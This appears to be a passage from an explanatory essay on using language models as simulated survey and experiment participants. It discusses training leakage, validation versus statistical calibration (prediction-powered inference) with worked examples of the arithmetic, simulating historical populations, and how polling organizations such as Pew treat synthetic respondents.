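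Studies involving race or ethnicity were an exception to the high success rate. With the other recorded features held equal, the odds that GPT-4 reproduced an effect were about a quarter as high in these studies. Cui and colleagues attribute this to developers training the model to avoid controversial answers.

*Identifying Non-Replicable Social Science Studies with Language Models* (2025) proposes using silicon samples to indicate which published findings would fail with new participants. That would save money if it worked, but a model biased toward confirming hypotheses would tend to predict success for the findings most in need of checking. The paper's example of a successful replication is based on Tversky and Kahneman's 1981 work, which is probably discussed in a model's training data.

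*Automated reproducibility assessments in the social and behavioral sciences* (2026) tried to measure recall directly. It gave a model a paper's reference and main claim, without the data, and asked for the effect size. It flagged the study as possibly contaminated if the answer was within 0.05 of the published value (Cohen's d). This test is better than asking for a few details, but it can err in both directions. A model that guessed at random, evenly between 0 and 1, would be flagged about 10 percent of the time for a typical effect, while a model that remembered only that an effect was positive would usually not be flagged.

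Researchers are also starting to train models on published experiments deliberately. *A Foundation Model to Measure and Predict Human Behaviour* (2026) trained a model on 63 studies from the collection that Cui and colleagues released, and kept others for testing. As with models trained on surveys, success on the studies it learned from would be little evidence about web text. To test later models trained on the whole collection, researchers will need experiments that people completed after the models' training cutoff.

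## When a model's answers support a claim about people

Researchers need new human answers to test a model. On the most cautious view of learned biases, they also need them whenever they use a model to support a claim about people. The fullest statement of this view is *This human study did not involve human subjects*, by Jessica Hullman of Northwestern University and colleagues, which separates three practices:

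- Validate then simulate: check the model against people on some questions, then use it alone on related ones.
- Simulate then validate: try out many ideas on the model, then test the promising ones on people.
- Statistical calibration: collect answers from both, and use the people's answers to correct the model's.

Hullman and colleagues think simulation is reasonable for exploring ideas, but that only calibration gives the guarantees researchers expect of a firm conclusion.

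### Why success on known questions does not guarantee success on new ones

Many studies of silicon samples, at least by implication, validate a model against human data and then use it to simulate people in new settings. Some claim only that a model that plays a game as people do will still do so when the number of rounds changes. Others claim much more; for example, Centaur's developers said that their model, which was trained on psychology experiments, could simulate human behaviour in any experiment that can be described in words.

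Such claims rely on how we judge each other. For example, we presume that someone who does well in a hard mathematics exam can do easier sums. Ludwig, Mullainathan and Rambachan (2024), in *Large Language Models*, describe an experiment in which participants saw how a person or a model had done on one question and guessed how that person or model would do on another. The participants guessed well for people but badly for models.

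Ludwig and colleagues, who are economists, ask when a researcher can use a model's answers in place of people's. One requirement is that the test material was not in the model's training data. They call a failure to meet it training leakage. To test for this, they gave GPT-4o the first half of the descriptions of 10,000 bills from the US Congress, and it completed 344 of them word for word. When they told it to ignore anything later than the bill's introduction, it still completed 330. With 10,000 headlines about companies, a similar instruction raised the number of exact completions from 60 to 73. Telling a model to ignore part of its training data evidently doesn't work, and these counts miss any text that a model has learned from but can't recite.

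They also report that GPT-4o correctly predicted whether a bill would pass the House 91.2 percent of the time, which they attribute to leakage. That figure is weak evidence of anything, because only 7.4 percent of the bills passed, so predicting that every bill would fail would have been right 92.6 percent of the time.

Researchers can avoid leakage by using a model with published weights and testing it on material written after its release. They can also list every question their conclusion is meant to cover and test the model on a random sample from the list. An economist might list all versions of a sharing game with two to ten players and various sums of money, run a random 50 of them with people, and use the results to estimate the model's accuracy across the whole list. Memorized games do not bias this estimate, since the model has probably memorized about the same share of the games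 the economist left out. This is the best version of validating and then simulating, but the estimate does not apply to games outside the list.

Errors in the model's answers are harder to deal with. Even small errors can ruin a comparison unless they are unrelated to what the researcher is comparing, in which case they do no harm. Suppose that 50 percent of younger people and 54 percent of older people support a policy, and a model puts the figures at 53 and 51. If the groups are the same size, the model gets the overall figure of 52 percent right but wrongly shows more support among younger people. Hullman and colleagues cite a simulation in which a model's labels were 90 percent accurate, yet an estimate based on them was off by about 30 percent, and the estimate's 95 percent confidence intervals contained the true value only about 40 percent of the time.

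The strong correlation that Hewitt and colleagues found between predicted and actual effects therefore does not justify leaving people out of the next study. Researchers could safely do so only if they knew that the model's errors were unrelated to the comparison, and they would need human answers to find that out.

### Using a model to choose what to test

Simulating a study with a model first is less risky because the final test is still done on people. A psychologist who thinks that mindfulness makes students study more could design the exercise in hundreds of ways, most of which would probably fail. If a model could pick out the designs likely to succeed, the psychologist would waste less money testing the others.

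The published results suggest caution about how to pick the exercises. In the final version of Cui and colleagues' study, models' answers showed a significant effect in roughly three quarters of cases, whether or not the original experiment had found one. Suppose that 100 of 1,000 possible exercises work, and that a model's answers show an effect for 77 of those and for 675 of the 900 that don't. The psychologist would then test 752 exercises, and 77 of them, or 10.2 percent, would work, compared with 10 percent if she chose at random.

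That calculation may be too pessimistic, since some effects that the original experiments missed could be real. Ranking ideas by predicted effect size should also work better than asking whether each effect is significant, because models are better at predicting which effects are relatively large. But rankings are least reliable when effects are small, as many are in the social sciences. Hullman and colleagues describe four simulated experiments in which a model got the direction of 10 out of 12 effects right, and both mistakes were about smaller effects.

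Screening also leaves some mistakes undiscovered, because nobody tests the ideas a model wrongly rejects. Testing a few rejected ideas, chosen at random, would show how often this happens. Hullman and colleagues suggest that laboratories publish their models' predictions along with what people did, so that researchers can learn how far to trust the rankings in each field.

Another proposed use does not require the model to resemble people. Before running a study, a researcher could have a model generate awkward but plausible data, such as results in which a treatment helps half the participants and harms the rest, and check whether the planned analysis would detect the opposing effects.

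### Correcting the model's average

Calibration starts from the model's answers but lets people's answers decide how far to trust them. Suppose a researcher has descriptions of 10,000 people who represent a country, and wants to know what share of the country would answer yes to a new question. A model answers for all 10,000. The researcher also asks 400 real people, chosen at random from the same population, and has the model predict each of their answers from the same kind of description. The corrected estimate is

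average model answer over the 10,000 + average of (person's answer − model's answer) over the 400

To see why this works, let f be a model's answer and Y a person's. On average, the first term equals the population mean of f, and the second equals the mean of Y minus the mean of f. However wrong the model is, adding the two terms cancels the mean of f and leaves the mean of Y, the quantity the researcher wants.

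Suppose the model answers yes for 62 percent of the 10,000. Among the 400 people, it predicts that 60 percent will say yes, but only 51 percent do. The prediction is 9 points too high, so the estimate is 62 − 9 = 53 percent. This is higher than the observed 51 percent because the model's predictions suggest that these 400 were slightly less inclined to say yes than the population as a whole.

Whether 53 is a better estimate than 51 depends on how much the differences vary from person to person. Counting yes as 1 and no as 0, the variance of the corrected estimate is

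variance of the model's answers / 10,000 + variance of the differences / 400

If the differences have a variance of 0.16, the variance of the estimate is 0.236 / 10,000 + 0.16 / 400 ≈ 0.00042, so the standard error is about 2.1 percentage points. Using only the people's answers gives a variance of 0.25 / 400 ≈ 0.00063 and a standard error of 2.5 points. The table compares these two results with the result for a worse model.

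| Method | Variance of differences | Standard error | Equivalent number of people |
|---|---|---|---|
| People only | | 2.5 points | 400 |
| Correction with a good model | 0.16 | 2.1 points | about 590 |
| Correction with a poor model | 0.44 | 3.4 points | about 220 |

With the poor model, the researcher would do better to ignore the simulation. For a yes-or-no question like this one, a variance of 0.16 means the model predicts about 83 percent of people correctly, and 0.44 means about 55 percent. The correction starts to help when the model predicts around 75 percent correctly. GPT-5.4 correctly predicted which life a person would prefer about two thirds of the time, so the correction would not have helped there.

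The correction removes any error that is the same for everyone. If a model rated every group 20 points too warmly on a feeling thermometer, the correction would remove all 20 points. But a model that gives everyone the same answer adds nothing, even if that answer matches the public's average perfectly, because the differences between its answers and people's answers vary exactly as much as people's answers do. The estimate is then just the 51 percent from people's own answers. Models often match a survey's average fairly well, but to improve the estimate they have to distinguish people who will say yes from people who will say no, and da Silva and colleagues found that models are poor at capturing such differences between people.

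In this method, which machine-learning researchers call prediction-powered inference, the language model only supplies the predictions. Mozer (2026) points out in *PPI is the Difference Estimator* that the formula for a mean is algebraically the same as one that survey statisticians published in 1976.

### How much a model can add

A researcher can guard against a poor model by giving it less weight. The weighted estimate is

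people's average − λ × (model's average for the 400 − model's average for the 10,000)

With λ = 1 this is the correction above, which gave 53 percent, and with λ = 0 it ignores the model and gives 51. The best value depends mainly on the correlation r between the model's answers and people's, which the researcher estimates from the 400. With n people, N simulated answers and the best weight, the estimate is as precise as a survey of this many people:

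n / (1 − r² × N / (N + n))

For the good model, r is about 0.67 and the best weight is about 0.66. The estimate becomes 52.3 percent and is as precise as a survey of about 700 people. For the poor model, r and the best weight are both about 0.10, and the estimate is as precise as a survey of 404 people, so weighting keeps the poor model from making the estimate worse, but the model adds almost no precision.

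As the number of simulated answers (N) grows, N / (N + n) approaches 1 and the formula approaches n / (1 − r²). The correlation r therefore limits how much adding simulated answers can help.

| Correlation between model and people | Most that 1,000 people can be worth |
|---|---|
| 0.20 | 1,042 |
| 0.35 | 1,140 |
| 0.50 | 1,333 |
| 0.70 | 1,961 |
| 0.90 | 5,263 |

The measured gains are near the top of this table. *The Mixed Subjects Design* (Broska, Howes and van Loon, 2025) adapted the method to social science, treating people as the standard and model predictions as observations that may or may not be informative. It combined 10,000 human decisions in moral dilemmas with 100,000 predicted ones. According to Hullman and colleagues, this made the human sample worth at most 11,275 people, a gain of about 13 percent, which implies a correlation of about 0.35 under the formula above. Another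 team gained up to 14 percent on two large social surveys, using 100 human answers. Jessica Hullman's blog post *Validating language models as study participants* (2025) put the gains in all such demonstrations at no more than about 15 percent.

Better models should raise the correlation, but people's inconsistency limits how far. Abdel Haq and colleagues estimated that people choosing between two lives in effect answered at random 30 percent of the time. Even a model given each person's true preference would then predict only 85 percent of the answers. If the choices split evenly overall, that accuracy corresponds to a correlation of 0.7, which would make a sample as informative as one about twice its size. A model that predicted only which life most people preferred would increase the effective sample size by about 21 percent in a study covering many pairs. A gain of 13 percent looks less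 disappointing by comparison, although moral dilemmas may be more or less predictable than choices between lives.

The value of the gain depends on the size of the study. If each participant costs $5, a gain of 13 percent saves about $6,400 in a study of 10,000 people but only $260 in a study of 400, before subtracting the cost of the simulation. *Using large language models as a source of human behavioral data* (van Loon and Kanopka, 2026) extends the method to randomized experiments and provides software that helps researchers divide a budget between human participants and model predictions. Hullman and colleagues ask whether researchers with enough human answers to estimate the model's error would be just as happy with those answers alone. They probably would be for an ordinary survey of a few hundred people.

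*How Well Do LLMs Predict Human Behavior?* (2026) proposes a measure that a researcher might prefer when deciding whether to use a model at all. The measure is the smallest number of human answers an ordinary prediction algorithm would have to learn from to predict as well as the language model. If that number is 50, the researcher can replace the model by asking 50 people and training the algorithm on their answers.

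### What the correction assumes

The correction works only if the people who answer come from the same population as the simulated cases. If the 400 people are psychology students and the 10,000 descriptions represent the whole country, the researcher has measured the model's error only for students. Slides for a 2026 lecture at the NBER, an American economics research organization, also require the human answers to come from the researcher's own sample. Weighting can help when researchers know how the two groups differ. Hullman and colleagues describe a method for convenience samples that gives a valid result if either the weights or the model of people's answers is correct.

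The language model must not have learned from the 400 people's answers, since it would then look more accurate for them than for everyone else. The researcher also has to use the same model and prompt for both sets of predictions. This may not be possible with a commercial chatbot, because the company might change the model between the two runs. The sample must also be large enough, because with only 20 people the estimated error is mostly chance, and no formula can guarantee a good estimate from a single small sample.

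A correction for the whole population can be wrong for every group within it. In the worked example, the average difference was −9 points, but it could have been −20 for one half of the country and +2 for the other. Mozer warns that unequal errors matter for subgroups and treatment effects. Researchers can instead estimate how the error varies with characteristics such as age and subtract a different amount for each person, but they still need enough real people of each kind, so the correction is hardest to estimate for the groups that are hardest to survey.

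Calibrating a model against survey answers also treats those answers as the truth. Suppose that 30 percent of people privately hold a prejudice, 15 percent admit it to an interviewer, and a model trained on more candid writing estimates 30 percent. Calibration would lower the model's estimate to about 15 percent. If web text records attitudes that people hide from researchers, as Caliskan and colleagues thought possible, calibration removes that information. Calibrated answers are evidence of what people would say in a survey, which is only one thing a researcher may mean by an attitude.

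Ludwig and colleagues labelled company headlines as good or bad news with five models and nine prompts, then related the labels to share prices. The size of the relationship, and sometimes its direction, changed with the model and prompt, so a researcher could keep trying prompts until one gave the desired result. Correction makes this search much less useful, however accurate the model is, because every prompt is then used to estimate the same quantity.

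They tested this by estimating how the topics of congressional bills relate to facts about their sponsors. In each simulated study of 5,000 bills, they revealed the human labels for only 250. The corrected estimates were close to unbiased for every model and prompt they tried, and more precise than estimates from the 250 labels alone. Trained readers usually agree on what a bill is about, but people agree much less about moral dilemmas, so researchers should not expect the same gains in surveys about them.

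### Populations nobody can survey

Researchers can't calibrate a model's answers when there is nobody to survey. Historical embeddings, such as those Garg and colleagues used for the twentieth century, describe associations in old books, but they can't answer new questions the way a language model trained only on old text could.

*In Silico Sociology* (Kozlowski, Kwon and Evans, 2024) uses GPT-3 to investigate whether American liberals and conservatives were already inclined to disagree about a pandemic before politicians and commentators took sides. Nobody had surveyed them about COVID-19 in 2019, but GPT-3's training text ended that October, so it contained nothing about the disease or the arguments that followed.

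Each prompt introduced a speaker as either a strong conservative and Trump voter or a strong liberal and Clinton voter. It then described COVID-19 as one of the biggest political issues and one aspect of it, such as compulsory masks, as controversial. The researchers asked 179 questions about 49 issues and collected 500 completions for each speaker and question, or 179,000 in total. They used embeddings to score whether each completion was closer in meaning to a phrase like "good idea" or one like "bad idea". In 84 percent of cases, the gap between liberals and conservatives had the same direction in the model's answers as in surveys from 2020. On 37 questions about established issues such as abortion and gun control, most wordings gave the right direction for 35.

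One could reasonably have expected the opposite result, with conservatives as the cautious side, because psychologists have linked conservatism to fear of threat and contamination, and Republicans had worried more than Democrats about Ebola in 2014.

But the 84 percent is weaker evidence than it seems. Guessing would get about half of the directions right, and a tiny predicted gap in the right direction counted as correct even if the real gap was huge. Many of the questions also restate one another. Most could be answered correctly by assuming that liberals favour public protection and conservatives favour personal choice, so the result is closer to a few successful predictions than to dozens. The model's answers did not follow even this rule consistently. It predicted that conservatives would be more willing than liberals to require proof of vaccination on planes and in bars, and it gave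 mixed answers about closing schools.

The prompts may have helped too. They described the pandemic as a political controversy, although why it became one is part of what the researchers wanted to explain. The researchers also wrote them knowing how Americans had divided. The 2020 surveys came after politicians had spoken, so they can show that writing from 2019 foreshadowed later opinion, but not what people would have said in 2019. Kozlowski and colleagues acknowledge that no data exist to test that.

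Simulating the past requires a model whose training text stops at the right date. Asking a current model to imagine that it is 2019 would not work. Ludwig and colleagues describe a test in which Llama 2 read transcripts of companies' earnings calls from September to November 2019 and predicted the risks ahead. It mentioned Covid-19 in more than a quarter of cases.

In 2024 Varnum and colleagues proposed building language models from historical text so that psychologists could study the minds of people long dead. Some models trained on text from known periods now exist. Ludwig and colleagues cite the StoriesLM family, from 2024, and another project from 2025. They recommend these models for keeping later events out of economic forecasts, but excluding later text also makes the models suitable for historical questions.

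A model trained on text from the right period can still be wrong about the population. The people who published in 1910 were a much narrower group than those who post online now, and far less of their text survives. Some of Garg and colleagues' embeddings were trained on a balanced historical corpus less than a ten-thousandth the size of OLMo 3's training corpus.

Researchers can check a model's answers in several ways, although none is as good as asking people. National opinion polls in the United States go back to the 1930s, so researchers could test whether a model trained on text through 1940 predicts poll results from 1941. For earlier periods, historians could use election returns, or letters and diaries kept out of the training text. Votes show only some attitudes, and people who left diaries were not typical.

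Researchers could also test this method on the present by training a model only on today's newspapers and books, then comparing its answers with living people's answers to the same questions. If the model did badly, there would be little reason to trust a similar model of 1910. If it did well, that would be encouraging, but only to the extent that newspapers reflected their public in 1910 as well as they do now, which nobody can test.

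Ludwig and colleagues advise researchers not to use a model's estimate when they can't collect human answers to correct it. Kozlowski and colleagues think simulated respondents can add weight to a debate without settling it. Each position is reasonable for a different kind of claim. A historian who already has speeches and letters suggesting that one group was more hostile to immigrants than another might treat a matching result from a model as one more clue. But a historian who used a simulation to report that 62 percent of Americans opposed immigration in 1910 would be claiming a precision that nobody could check.

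### Measurement or forecast

Polls of living people raise a similar question about what would show that a figure is right. In *Frontiers in Making up People*, an October blog post for a class on forecasting, Recht (2026) asks whether a poll is a measurement or a forecast. A measurement describes something that exists now, such as the share of voters who support a candidate, while a forecast predicts a quantity that does not exist yet, such as the number of votes the candidate will receive.

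Recht sees nothing wrong with leaving people out of a forecast. Some experts predict elections from economic growth, the president's approval rating and whether the incumbent is running, and the vote count shows whether they were right. Recht considers language models excellent at prediction, and cites new work by Eva Vivalt in which the models predicted the results of economics experiments published in 2026 with surprising accuracy. Public opinion is harder, because there is no official count to check an estimate against.

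Ordinary polls also rely on predictive models, which pollsters use to adjust for the many people who refuse to answer. Recht suspects that pollsters could often forecast an election from these models without the poll. When silicon samples disagreed with the Pew Research Center's human panel, Recht asked which of the two was right.

Researchers can treat a silicon sample, a set of survey answers simulated by a model, as a forecast of what people would say if asked, and can test it by asking them. An uncorrected simulation then deserves trust to the extent that similar forecasts have been accurate on comparable new questions. Calibrating the simulation against people's answers turns it into a measurement, because those answers determine where the estimate is centred and the model only reduces the noise. Neither method settles what a survey answer means, which is Recht's deeper worry about polling.

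The distinction matters more once simulated results are published. *Public Opinion in the Age of AI* warns that AI can blur the line between measuring opinion and manufacturing it. If a newspaper reports a simulated finding that 62 percent of the public supports a policy, some readers may warm to the policy because it seems popular, and later models may learn the figure from the article. A later survey of real people might then appear to confirm the simulated figure.

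In *Artificial intelligence and the future of public opinion research*, published in *Nature*, Hillygus, Rothschild and colleagues (2026) argue that generative AI affects every stage of a survey and that synthetic respondents pose a real risk. They do not expect surveys to become obsolete, however, and note that the field has adapted to new technology many times before. Deane (2026), in *How Pew Research Center is – and is not – using AI in our work*, says that the center does not use AI "to create or model synthetic public opinion". Its researchers may use AI to sort people's written answers into categories, and they promise to describe any meaningful use in the report's methodology section.

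Pew's rule seems to exclude even calibrated simulations, which Hullman and colleagues would accept. Pew gives up little, because its American panel has about 10,000 members and a gain of 13 percent would reduce a margin of error of 1 point to about 0.9. An organization that can afford only a few hundred interviews has more reason to want the extra precision. If it publishes a calibrated figure, readers need to know how many people answered the question, how the organization chose them, and what the estimate would have been without the model.
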